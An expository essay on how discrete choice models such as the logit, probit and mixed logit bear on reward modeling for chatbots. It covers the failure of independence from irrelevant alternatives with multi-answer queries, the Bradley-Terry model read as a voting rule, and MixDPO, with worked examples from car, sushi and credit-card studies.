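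After training on pairs, the reward model almost always gave the GPT-4 answer the higher score and picked the preferred answer in about 70% of the test pairs, which was about the best it could do when 30% of the choices went the other way. After training on queries with four answers, it tended to give the GPT-3.5 answer the higher score, and its accuracy fell below 50%, even though the annotators' tastes had not changed.

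A little arithmetic explains the reversal. Suppose that 30% of annotators choose the short answer and that the other 70%, who don't care which long answer they get, split evenly among the three. Each long answer then receives 23.3% of the choices. A logit gives the highest score to the answer with the largest share, so the short answer comes out on top:

| | Share among four answers | Share in a pair, actual | Share in a pair, as the logit infers it from four |
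|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 30% | 30% | 56% |
| Each long answer | 23.3% | 70% | 44% |

The short answer's fitted score is ln(30 / 23.3), or 0.25, higher than a long answer's. If the scores were fitted to pairs instead, the short answer's would be 0.85 lower than a long answer's. These gaps differ by ln 3, or 1.10, because the majority splits its votes among three long answers, leaving each with a third of them.

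The order flips when the minority is larger than 25%, because its share then exceeds a third of the majority's. With nine interchangeable long answers, the threshold falls to 10%. Even a minority too small to reverse the order distorts the scores. If 24% preferred the short answer, the long ones would still score higher, but by only 0.05 instead of 1.15.

(Xu and colleagues' own explanation contains a slip. They consider an annotator who picks the concise answer from a pair with probability 2/5, and write that under IIA two more informative answers would raise this to 2/3. It would actually fall to 2/11. The figure of 2/3 is what a logit would infer about a pair from annotators who picked the concise answer out of four with probability 2/5. Their conclusion does not depend on this.)

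The researchers report results for only one prompt, although they write that other prompts gave similar results. Both the 30–70 split and the annotators' indifference among similar answers are nearly built into the setup. The experiment therefore shows what the logit does with such a population, but not how closely real annotators resemble it. Real annotators probably care a little about which of three long answers they get, but the logit should still fail because the majority would still divide its votes among the three.

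A nested logit would correct the scores if someone specified which answers belong together. With the three long answers in one nest, the long style gets the higher score for any λ below 0.77, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.4 between the long answers' utilities. A rough idea of how similar the answers are would therefore be enough here. But a preference dataset doesn't list nests, so a developer would have to derive them, perhaps from how similarly a language model represents the texts. Xu and colleagues leave the design of better algorithms to future work.

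### Why pairs are safer

Most reward models learn from pairs, and the researchers say the flaw "is not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then train the chatbot to maximize the reward. Their theoretical results help explain why.

They imagine two types of people, each of whom likes one style of answer and is indifferent among answers in that style. The chatbot that writes the answers produces both styles at random. Queries in which all the answers have the same style don't affect the logit's estimate of which style is better. In the mixed queries, the logit in effect compares a style's share of the votes with its share of the answers. If its share of the answers is larger, the style gets the lower score.

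In their simulation, 60% of people prefer style 1, and the chatbot already writes in that style 80% of the time. Their formula implies that style 1 supplies 66% of the answers in mixed queries of four. It gets the lower score because it wins only 60% of the votes, which is less than its share of the answers. In the simulations with larger queries, given enough data, the trained chatbot almost always wrote in the style that only 40% preferred. This happened because the chatbot already wrote mostly in the popular style, so the queries contained many similar answers that split the votes for that style.

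A mixed pair contains one answer in each style. The more popular style wins more than half of the votes and gets the higher score, regardless of how the chatbot writes.

The tuning step adds no further distortion. It multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's score, so the new probability of a style depends on the style's total old probability and its score, not on how many wordings share that total. Direct preference optimization leads to the same trained chatbot in this analysis, so it is also safe with pairs and fails with longer lists in the same way.

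Longer lists do occur in practice. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests several replies to a customer service worker, who sends one of them. They suggest that breaking each choice into pairs could be more robust. In their own example, this works if annotators rank all four answers but not if they only pick a favorite. With only favorites, each of the 30 annotators in 100 who choose the short answer produces three pairs in which it beats a long one. Each of the other 70 produces one pair in which a long answer beats the short one, and two pairs of long answers. The short answer then wins 90 of the 160 pairs in which it appears, or 56%, the same as the logit estimate from four answers. With full rankings, the 70 would place the short answer last, so it would lose three pairs for each of them and win only 30% overall.

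Two other training methods go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make the chatbot reflect the range of people's preferences, so that if 60% prefer one idea and 40% another, it expresses them 60% and 40% of the time. It uses the logarithm of the chatbot's probability for a text as that text's score. Fitting the pairs then makes each individual text that expresses the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each text that expresses the other. But the two ideas may not have the same number of possible wordings. In the researchers' example, the popular idea has ten wordings and the other has N, so the chatbot expresses the popular idea with probability

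15 / (15 + N)

This gives the intended 60% with ten wordings of the other idea, but only 13% with 100 wordings and 1.5% with 1,000. The researchers prove that sequence likelihood calibration, a related method, fails in the same way. They expect both methods to favor long answers, because there are far more ways to write a thousand words than to write ten. They did not test this theoretical prediction on a real chatbot.

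### What pairs cannot show

Pairwise comparisons avoid the reversal, but they also don't show which answers appeal to the same people. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that even an unlimited number of pairwise choices cannot determine the correlations between utilities in a correlated probit model with three or more options. For any set of averages and correlations, infinitely many other sets give exactly the same choice probabilities for every pair.

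The case where all average utilities are zero shows why. Each option then wins half the time in any pair, whatever the correlations are. Commuters would split evenly between any two of the car, the red bus and the blue bus, whether the buses are copies or unrelated. But when all three are offered at once, the car's share is 33% if the buses are unrelated and 50% if they are copies, under the assumptions of the earlier probit example.

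Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Once the analyst has fixed the zero point and the overall scale, a correlated probit for three options has four unknowns, but the three possible pairs supply only three probabilities. With n options, there are n − 2 fewer probabilities than unknowns.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise choices and choices of the best of three options are together enough to determine a probit model. The two kinds of choice give the probability of every possible ranking of three options, and only one probit model fits all of those probabilities. Their estimation method is close to the best possible, and the number of observations it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. That is manageable for a menu, but a chatbot can write more answers than anyone could compare. A reward model would therefore have to predict the correlations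 from the texts, as it already predicts the scores.

One experiment tested how much correlations help predict choices. For each simulated person, the model received the person's ranking of four out of six options and predicted the choice between the other two. The table shows the median accuracy.

| Average utilities | Utilities across options | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
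|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Independent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All equal | Random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| All equal | Covariances of plus or minus one | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Different | Independent | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Different | Random correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Different | Covariances of plus or minus one | 79% | 95% | 95% |

When all options are equally popular, the logit predicts no better than chance, because it learns nothing about one option from a person's opinion of another. The probit trained on best-of-three choices does much better wherever correlations exist. The probit trained on pairs is no better than chance in the equal-average cases. It does worse than the logit when utilities are independent but differ on average, apparently because it learns correlations that are not there. It does well in the last row, however. When averages differ, the probability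 for a pair depends on both the correlation and the gap between the averages, so pairs give some information about both but do not fully separate them.

The gain over the logit nearly disappears with real people. The researchers used ratings of jokes and of films from Netflix and MovieLens, together with a Japanese survey of sushi preferences, and made 16 comparisons with different subsets and descriptions of the items. The best-of-three probit beat the pairwise probit in all of them, by one to five percentage points. Its median accuracy was the same as the logit's in 14 comparisons, one point lower in one, and two points higher (68% against 66%) in the part of the sushi survey where everyone had ranked every item. The researchers call the improvement over the logit modest and explain that average popularity matters a great deal in these datasets. If most people like the same films, knowing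 one person's taste adds little to the prediction.

The estimated correlations are nevertheless plausible. People who like *Spider-Man* tend to like *Spider-Man 2* (a correlation of 0.56), and people who like *Memento* tend not to like *Pearl Harbor* (−0.41).

Correlations matter more when someone has to choose several options together. The researchers used their sushi models to design a short menu, from which each customer would take the item she likes best. Under every model, the best one-item menu was fatty tuna. The logit's two-item menu added ordinary tuna, the next best item on average. But the same customers tend to like both kinds of tuna, so adding the second does little for people who don't like the first. The best-of-three probit's menu paired fatty tuna with sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate and which appeals to those who care less for tuna. More people in the test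 group found their favorite sushi on the probit's menus of two and three items than on the logit's. This is only a rough measure of a menu's value, since it ignores how much a person minds getting her second choice.

A chatbot that offers a user three drafts of a letter has a similar problem. If it shows the three highest-scoring drafts, they may be nearly identical.

### When the right order is enough

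Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton take a more relaxed view of what a reward model has to get right. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that it does not need accurate choice probabilities, because developers use it to find good answers. It is enough if the learned score r̂ puts any two answers a and b in the same order as their true score r:

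(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) × (r(a) − r(b)) > 0

They call this order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true score satisfies it, so stretching the gaps between scores leaves them order consistent. On this view, the Bradley-Terry model is one way to learn the order, and there may be better ones.

They tested an ordinary classifier as the alternative. It sees one answer at a time, labeled as a winner or a loser, and learns to predict the label. Its score for an answer is the log-odds of winning. They compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using two public datasets of prompts from Anthropic and six versions of small open language models. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues on overoptimization, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the annotators. The researchers made it err between 5% and 38% of the time, a range they consider realistic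 for people. To evaluate a reward model, they took the answer it scored highest out of 500 for each prompt and checked that answer's gold score.

Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifiers did better, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. This is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry formula isn't needed for picking the best of many answers, since that depends only on how the answers are ranked.

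In the same experiments, reward models trained on pairs of similar-quality answers to the same prompt also often brought no improvement. Comparing answers to different prompts helped most in these cases. On average, two randomly sampled answers to a prompt were about as close in gold score as the pairs chosen for their similarity, so ordinary preference data may often have this weakness.

The order-consistency argument does not apply to the failure that Xu and colleagues found with four answers, because the order was wrong. A classifier trained on the same labels would also have scored the short answer higher, because the short answer won 30% of its queries and each long answer won about 23%. With pairs, the two papers' findings are largely consistent: IIA does little damage if the reward model has the order right and the developer only wants the top answer.

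According to Sun and colleagues, the order of the scores is enough for sampling-based optimization, such as picking the best of 500 answers, and for contextual bandits, in which a system repeatedly chooses one action for the situation at hand. The order is not enough for the usual reinforcement learning step with a penalty. Suppose the old chatbot gives three answers equally often and the penalty strength τ is 1. If the answers score 0, 1 and 2, the tuned chatbot gives the best one 67% of the time. If they score 0, 1 and 10, it gives the best one more than 99% of the time, although the order is the same.

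Whenever training averages over good and bad outcomes, the order of the answers is not enough to determine which approach is better, because the size of the gaps between their scores also matters. Suppose a cautious way of handling medical questions always produces the middle of three ranked answers, while a bolder way produces the best answer half the time and the worst the other half. If the answers score 0, 1 and 10, the bolder way has the higher average, 5 against 1. If they score 0, 9 and 10, the cautious way has the higher average, 9 against 5.

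Choosing several answers to show together also requires knowing the correlations, as it does for the sushi menu. There may also be no single correct order. Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has one true utility and that an annotator who picks the answer with the lower utility has made an error, which becomes less likely as the gap grows. But the simulated annotators who chose the short answer about Oppenheimer made no error, because they had been asked to prefer a concise one.

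## Alternative-fuel cars: mixed logit and people who want different things

A logit with a single set of coefficients treats every disagreement between people as noise. Noise is a poor description of the simulated annotators who chose the short answer about Oppenheimer, since they wanted something different from the others. Economists call such differences preference heterogeneity and usually model them with a mixed logit, a logit whose coefficients vary across people. In the 1990s they used it to study whether Californians would buy cars that did not run on gasoline.

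### The survey

California was drawing up quotas for vehicles that ran on electricity, compressed natural gas or methanol, and needed to know how many people would want one. Few such cars were on sale, so researchers asked about hypothetical ones. Starting in June 1993, they interviewed 7,387 households by telephone and then sent out questionnaires. Each choice question described three vehicles with different fuels, each available in two body types, and the respondent picked one of the six combinations. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) reproduces an example with an electric vehicle priced at $21,000 with a range of 80 miles, a natural gas one at $19,000 with 120 miles, and a methanol one at $23,000 with 300 miles.

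*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) analyzes one choice from each of 4,654 respondents. Its first model is one that Brownstone and Train (1999) fitted in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*. The model has 21 coefficients, for attributes such as price, range and luggage space. Seventeen are the same for everyone, and the other four, for electric power, natural gas, vehicle size and luggage space, are normally distributed across the population.

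### Averaging over tastes

Write β for one person's list of coefficients and xᵢ for the attributes of vehicle i. If the analyst knew β, the probability of choosing i would be the ordinary logit formula:

Lᵢ(β) = exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)

The analyst does not know it, and therefore averages the formula over all the values β might take, weighting each by how common it is:

P(i) = ∫ Lᵢ(β) f(β | θ) dβ

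Here f is the distribution of tastes in the population, and θ stands for its means and standard deviations, which the analyst wants to estimate. With only two types of people, the integral is a weighted average of two logits. The averaged probabilities do not satisfy IIA, even though each person's choices still do.

The integral has no exact solution in general, so the analyst approximates it with random draws. The method is called simulated maximum likelihood:

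1. Guess the fixed coefficients and the means and standard deviations of the varying ones.
2. For one respondent, draw four random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Multiply each by its standard deviation and add the mean. The result is the set of tastes of one imaginary person.
3. Use the logit formula to compute the probability that this imaginary person would pick the vehicle the respondent picked.
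4. Repeat this for 250 imaginary people and average the probabilities.
5. Do the same for every respondent, with new draws for each, and add up the logarithms of the averages.
6. Adjust the guesses to raise this sum, and go through the steps again with the same random numbers, until no adjustment raises it further.

If the computer drew new random numbers at every round, the sum would jump around even when the guesses hardly changed. Using too few draws biases the estimates, because the logarithm of an average over few draws is too low on average. This bias vanishes in large samples if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the number of respondents. That square root is 68 here, but McFadden and Train expect samples of moderate size to need considerably more draws. For a slightly different model of the same survey, Brownstone and colleagues found even 500 draws too few and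 used 1,000.

### The spread of tastes

The table compares some of the estimates with those of a plain logit.

| Attribute | Plain logit | Mixed logit, mean | Mixed logit, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, divided by log of income | −0.185 | −0.264 | 0 (same for all) |
| Range | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0 (same for all) |
| Operating cost | −0.768 | −1.224 | 0 (same for all) |
| Size | 0.935 | 1.435 | 7.455 |
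| Luggage space | 0.501 | 1.702 | 5.994 |

The plain logit gives everyone the same mild preference for larger vehicles. In the mixed logit, the standard deviation of the size coefficient is five times its mean, so about 58% of people prefer larger vehicles and 42% prefer smaller ones. A single coefficient cannot represent this disagreement about whether larger is better. McFadden and Train caution that the spreads are so large that they probably reflect unmeasured similarities between vehicles as well as tastes.

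The mixed logit's coefficients for price, range, operating cost and size are about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large as the plain logit's. They are larger because the plain logit had put the differences in taste into its random part, which shrank its coefficients, not because people became more sensitive to price. The ratios between these four change little, and Brownstone and Train conclude that a plain logit may be good enough for estimating what people would pay for an attribute. However, the coefficient for luggage space more than tripled, while those for vans and trucks hardly grew.

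The mixed logit fits only slightly better than the plain logit. Random guessing would give each chosen vehicle a probability of 16.7%. The plain logit gives it a geometric average of 20.4%, and the mixed logit 20.5%. With thousands of respondents, this difference is enough for a statistical test to reject the plain logit, but one choice per person evidently provides little information about how tastes vary across people.

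### What the spread does to forecasts

The forecasts change much more than the fit. Brownstone and colleagues used the survey to forecast the sales of 37 kinds of new vehicle in a scenario for 1998, this time letting tastes vary for operating cost and for each of the four fuels. The plain logit predicted a 20% market share for vehicles that did not run on gasoline, while the mixed logit predicted 42%.

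Among people without any college education, the estimated average taste for electric cars was clearly negative, at −1.38, but the standard deviation was 5.16, so about 39% of them liked electric power. A car can sell to the people who like it even if the average person does not.

The two models also predict different losses for the other vehicles when electric vehicles are introduced. In the plain logit, every other vehicle loses the same 8% of its buyers, as IIA requires. In the mixed logit, the cheaper gasoline subcompact loses 21% and a large gasoline SUV loses 7%. People who care a lot about running costs tend to choose either a small gasoline car or an electric one, so these compete for the same buyers.

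These results don't show which forecast is better, because the scenario left out used cars and the cost of replacing batteries, and the researchers did not compare the forecasts with actual sales. When they added data on 607 vehicles that households had bought, the two forecasts fell to 6% and 18%, so the choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of model.

A badly chosen distribution can also produce implausible predictions. Brownstone and Train at first gave the price coefficient a normal distribution, which always implies that some people prefer higher prices. The model therefore predicted that a large, expensive gasoline car would gain buyers if its price rose by 20%. Similarly, a third of the simulated respondents in Brownstone and colleagues' model preferred higher operating costs. The usual remedy is a log-normal distribution, which gives the coefficient the same sign for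 everyone. When Brownstone and Train tried it for eight attributes, the estimation failed until they fixed each coefficient's standard deviation to equal its mean. The resulting model fitted the choices no better than the one with four varying tastes, although it implied different forecasts.

### What the approximation theorem promises

McFadden and Train also proved their paper's best-known result, that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes under three conditions. Utility must be bounded, it must change continuously with attributes and tastes, and ties must have probability zero. Then for any tolerance, such as a tenth of a percentage point, there is a mixed logit whose choice probabilities are all within that tolerance of the model's, for every kind of person and every set of options up to a given size.

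The proof first replaces the utility function with a polynomial that is almost equal to it and treats the unobserved parts of each term as random coefficients. It then makes the model a mixed logit by adding a Gumbel error to each option's utility, small enough that it rarely changes which option has the highest utility. Mixed logit can therefore approximate choices between red and blue buses, as well as the choices of people with opposite tastes.

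The theorem establishes that a suitable mixed logit exists, but McFadden and Train point out that it does not show which distribution to use or how many terms to include, and that the data may not identify the parameters. The theorem also applies only to random utility models, which exclude people whose ranking of two options depends on a third.

Their simulations show that a test can miss large differences in taste when data are limited. They generated 1,000 choices among three options from a population in which half the people liked an attribute (a coefficient of 1.5) and half disliked it (−0.5). They then tested whether tastes varied, at a 5% significance level. Over 1,000 repetitions, the test detected the variation 8% of the time, barely above the 5% expected if everyone had the same tastes. With one choice per person, the variation looked almost the same as noise. The detection rate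 rose to 40% when half the people cared only about one attribute and the other half only about another.

### Sixty percent against forty

A Bradley-Terry reward model puts everyone's choices into one score. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B by 3 units. The first group then chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second group 4.7% of the time. Together they choose A

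0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 4.7% = 45.8%

of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model scores A lower than B by ln(54.2 / 45.8), or 0.17.

The model scores B higher because the minority picks it almost every time, while the majority often wavers. This score therefore differs from the majority preference, which is for A, and from the mean difference in utility, which is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Stronger preferences affect the score only by making annotators' answers more consistent. If 80% preferred A by 1 unit and 20% preferred B by 10, the model would score A higher by 0.34, although the mean difference in utility would be −1.2. The 20% already choose B almost every time, so caring even more about it would give them almost no more influence.

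(Even the mean is less objective than it looks. It assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same to both groups, when the unit is really the size of each person's noise.)

The pooled score hides the conflict between the two groups, but more choices from the same people would reveal it. If each annotator judged the pair twice, with fresh noise each time, 73% would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% if they all shared the pooled score. A mixed logit can use this information by multiplying the probabilities of each person's choices together before averaging over tastes. This requires knowing who made each choice, which the standard preference dataset doesn't record.

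### The reward model as a voting rule

With more than two answers, the pooled score ranks them by their Borda count, which here is the average probability that people prefer the answer to another answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, proves this for Bradley-Terry training when choices depend on a "hidden context" missing from the reward model's input, such as the type of annotator. The name "Borda count" comes from a voting method that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it.

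The Borda count can rank another answer above one that would win every head-to-head vote. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose also that they answer without noise and compare every pair equally often.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
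| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A beats both B and C, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The reward model nevertheless gives B the highest score, because everybody prefers B to C. It predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If C were not in the data, A would score higher than B.

This qualifies the earlier finding that training on pairs is safe. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, each annotator cared only about an answer's style and was indifferent between answers in the same style. When annotators have preferences among all three answers, training on pairs can also rank the majority's favorite second.

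Sometimes there is no majority favorite. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recall the classic case of three equal groups who rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no set of scores can agree with all three majorities.

The same paper's explanation for why RLHF works well in practice, despite violating so many voting principles, is that usually only one annotator labels each pair. Every pair in the data then has a single winner instead of a 60–40 split. The researchers prove that a reward model trained on such data gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. Where several annotators label the same pair, the researchers propose keeping only the majority's verdict. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates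 by the number of rivals they beat. In the table's example, this would put A first, with two victories to B's one.

The guarantee for single labels is limited because the "winner" is only the answer that won its comparisons in the dataset, and the one person who labeled a pair may belong to the minority. In the example, a lone annotator would choose B over A 40% of the time. A neural network also scores an answer partly from other people's labels on similar texts, so it may still average over annotators even when no pair has two labels. Majority labels avoid the problem of a lone annotator in the minority, but they discard the margins, so a 51 to 49 vote affects the scores as much as a unanimous one. This matters because the size of the gaps between scores affects how the chatbot is tuned.

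Micha (2025) makes a more basic criticism in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. She argues that fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood makes sense if people share one true preference and report it with errors, but people can legitimately disagree because they have different values. She also reports that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry training can violate Pareto optimality by ranking one answer above another that everyone prefers. An alternative based on the Copeland rule avoids this and respects pairwise majorities when a consistent ranking exists.

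The mixed logit is a random utility model that does not assume a shared truth, so Micha goes too far in attributing that assumption to all random utility models. Her criticism does fit the version developers use, which has one score for everyone.

A mixed logit can describe a population in which 60% want one thing and 40% another, but it doesn't determine how much each group should count. A car maker can avoid that question by building for both groups, while a developer with one chatbot has to answer it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every training method amounts to a rule for collective decisions, whether or not anyone chose it as one. The survey also notes, following Dai and Fleisig, that the comparison with voting is imperfect because elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write endlessly many answers and changes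 while people are judging it.

### Scale or taste

People can differ in how consistently they choose as well as in what they want. In the notation of the first section, person n's utility from option i is

Uₙᵢ = μₙ (αₙ·xᵢ) + εₙᵢ

where αₙ holds the person's tastes and μₙ the person's scale. The choices depend only on the product μₙαₙ, so a large scale makes all of a person's coefficients large together.

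Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain why no model can separate the two. They consider buyers of efficient appliances, who can get a rebate or cheap financing. Some people respond strongly to any offer, which raises the correlation between the two coefficients. Others dislike borrowing and want the rebate, which lowers it. Differences in scale also raise it. If the analyst estimates a correlation of 0.3, that figure combines all three influences, and the analyst cannot tell from the choices how much each contributes.

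Many researchers had claimed to measure differences in scale with models that allow only one source of correlation. Hess and Train reply that the "scale" parameter in such a model captures whatever correlation the data contain. A mixed logit with six varying coefficients has 15 correlations, which the single-source models replace with one number.

Brownstone and colleagues estimated the scale of the survey answers relative to that of real car purchases. In the plain logit it was 0.45, so the survey answers seemed more than twice as noisy as the purchases. Once the model allowed for different tastes in fuel, the scale was 1.63, and the survey answers seemed less noisy than the purchases. Much of the apparent noise in the survey answers had been disagreement about electric, gas and methanol cars.

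Developers can make the same mistake with annotators. An annotator whose choices often contradict the reward model may be careless or may want different things from an answer. Dropping such annotators to clean the data would probably remove some of each kind.

### MixDPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) brought the mixed logit to chatbot training in *MixDPO*. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that skips the separate reward model. In DPO, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). Here Δ compares the two answers by how much training has raised the chatbot's probability of giving each, and β is a fixed number, often 0.1. MixDPO treats β as the strength of a preference, lets it vary, and averages the probability over its distribution:

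P(A over B) = E[1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))]

Training adjusts the distribution of β along with the chatbot. The researchers tried a log-normal distribution, which they approximated with 16 random draws per update, and a gamma distribution, for which they could compute the average from a formula. Both allow only positive values.

They trained two small open models on three datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment contain diverse annotators' judgments on questions about values, while Anthropic HH is more uniform. On 425 test examples from each dataset, GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

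| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

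The log-normal version never did worse than DPO, but only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version had the largest gain, 12 points on Community Alignment with Pythia, but lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. The paper's claim that its method improves results for subgroups "without aggregate tradeoffs" therefore holds for at most one version. On PRISM, both versions widened the gap between the chatbot's log-probabilities for preferred and rejected answers in every demographic group. This is only moderate evidence of better alignment, because the gap can also widen when training moves the chatbot further from where it started. In DPO, β also sets the penalty for such movement. Since the researchers compared MixDPO with DPO at a single value of β, some of the gains may come from a better average β rather than from its spread.

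Varying only the strength of preference cannot represent people who prefer different options. If Δ is positive, the probability of choosing A exceeds 50% for every positive β, so everyone in the model leans towards A, some slightly and others strongly. In the 60/40 example, MixDPO could match the 45.8% exactly, but it would do so by making everyone lean towards B, including the majority who prefer A.

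MixDPO also draws a new β for every comparison, so it never connects two choices by the same annotator. Averaging the logistic curves then gives another S-shaped curve through 50% that is steep in the middle and flattens out slowly, so choices that strongly contradict the current scores affect the model less. This effect has little to do with pluralism, but it may explain why the method helps with messy data.

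Imai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that MixDPO models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. They also cite the approximation theorem, but it does not apply to MixDPO. The theorem requires many coefficients that can vary separately and change sign, like those for the size of a car, and MixDPO has only one, which is always positive. For the same reason, the spread of β does not isolate variation in preference strength. The spread stayed wider on PRISM and Community Alignment than on Anthropic HH, which they read as greater variation in strength. By Hess and Train's argument, it could equally come from annotators who wanted opposite things.

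### Modeling the annotator's rationality

A developer can also predict each annotator's scale from what it knows about her. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the reward by a factor that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as age or education, and call this factor rationality. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward's weights slightly with the factor fixed and adjusting the factor's weights with the reward fixed. The loss is convex in either set of weights alone but not in both together, so the convergence proof requires a starting point close enough to the true weights.

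The method also gives confidence intervals for the rewards. A developer who picks the best of several answers can then choose the one with the highest lower bound, which avoids answers that score well only because their reward estimates are uncertain.

Unlike the strength in MixDPO, the rationality factor can be negative. The model can therefore represent annotators who prefer the opposite of what others prefer, but it treats them as "non-expert or even adversarial" and as choosing the worse answer. A negative factor also reverses all of a person's tastes at once, so the model can't represent someone who likes short answers when others like long ones but values accuracy as much as they do.

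Which group counts as irrational can depend on whose factor the developer fixes. Doubling the factor and halving the reward would leave every probability unchanged, so Liu, Lu and Sun fix one part of the factor in advance. Suppose a developer applies this method to the 60% who prefer A by 1 unit and the 40% who prefer B by 3, and knows which group each person belongs to. If the developer sets the majority's factor to 1, the fitted reward is 1 unit higher for A and the minority's factor is −3. If the developer sets the minority's factor to 1 instead, the fitted reward is 3 units higher for B and the majority's factor is −1/3. Both versions predict the same choices.

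## Credit cards for 946 bank customers: estimating each person's preferences

A mixed logit describes how tastes vary across a population, but a company deciding which customers to write to needs to know what each one prefers. Few people answer enough questions for the company to estimate their preferences from their answers alone. Hierarchical Bayes estimates the population's distribution of preferences and each person's preferences together, so that one customer's answers help to interpret another's. Greg Allenby and James Ginter's 1995 study of credit cards is an early example.

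### The bank's questions

A regional bank wanted to offer credit cards to people outside its home region, and interviewers telephoned 946 of its current customers. Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005) describe the study and print its estimates in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*. Each question offered two cards that differed in only two attributes. For example, one card had a medium fixed interest rate and a medium annual fee, while the other had a high rate and a low fee. The seven attributes were interest rate, reward program, annual fee, bank, rebate, credit line and grace period. The analysts set the part-worth of one level of each attribute to zero, which left 14 part-worths to estimate.

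Each customer answered 13 to 17 questions, for a total of 14,799 answers. That averages fewer than 16 answers per person to estimate 14 part-worths, and each person's questions covered only some of the attributes. For example, someone who traded interest rates against annual fees did not choose between rebates and credit lines. So no customer's answers alone could determine all of her part-worths. The data are public and, according to R Documentation's *Bank Card Conjoint Data*, identify each respondent by number, so anyone can see which answers came from the same person.

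Rossi (2006), in *Analyzing Marketing Data with an R-based Bayesian Approach*, writes the probability that customer h picks the first card as

P(card 1 over card 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x₁ − x₂)·βₕ))

where x₁ and x₂ describe the cards and βₕ lists the customer's part-worths. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with x·βₕ as a card's score. By the study's estimates, a customer with average part-worths would score the first card in the example at 4.48 and the second at 3.97, and would pick the first 63% of the time. An ordinary reward model would use one β for everybody.

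### A model with two levels

The study's other level describes where the part-worths come from:

βₕ = Γzₕ + ξₕ, with ξₕ ~ Normal(0, V)

Here zₕ contains a constant and the customer's age, income and gender. The matrix Γ converts these into the part-worths expected for such a customer, and ξₕ is the difference between her actual part-worths and the expected ones. The matrix V contains the variance of each part-worth across customers and the covariance of each pair, which shows whether people who like one feature tend to like another. Apart from the demographics, this is a mixed logit with normally distributed coefficients. The analyst completes the model with vague priors for Γ and V.

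The unknowns are 946 × 14 = 13,244 personal part-worths, 56 numbers in Γ and 105 in V. No formula gives their joint distribution, so the computer draws samples from it with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Start with a guess for every unknown.
2. Take one customer and propose a small random change to her part-worths. For the old and the new values, multiply the probability of her actual answers by how common such part-worths are in the population as currently estimated. Accept the change if this product rises. If it falls, accept the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old.
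3. Do the same for all the other customers.
4. Treat the 946 sets of part-worths as if they were data, and draw a new Γ from a regression of the part-worths on the demographics.
5. Draw a new V from the spread of the part-worths around that regression.
6. Go back to step 2, and repeat thousands of times.

Steps 4 and 5 do not use the answers, because once the part-worths are known, the answers add no information about the population. This keeps each step simple even though the whole model is large. Allenby and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds, and the draws stabilized after about 6,000. Rossi's run of the same length took two and a half hours in 2006.

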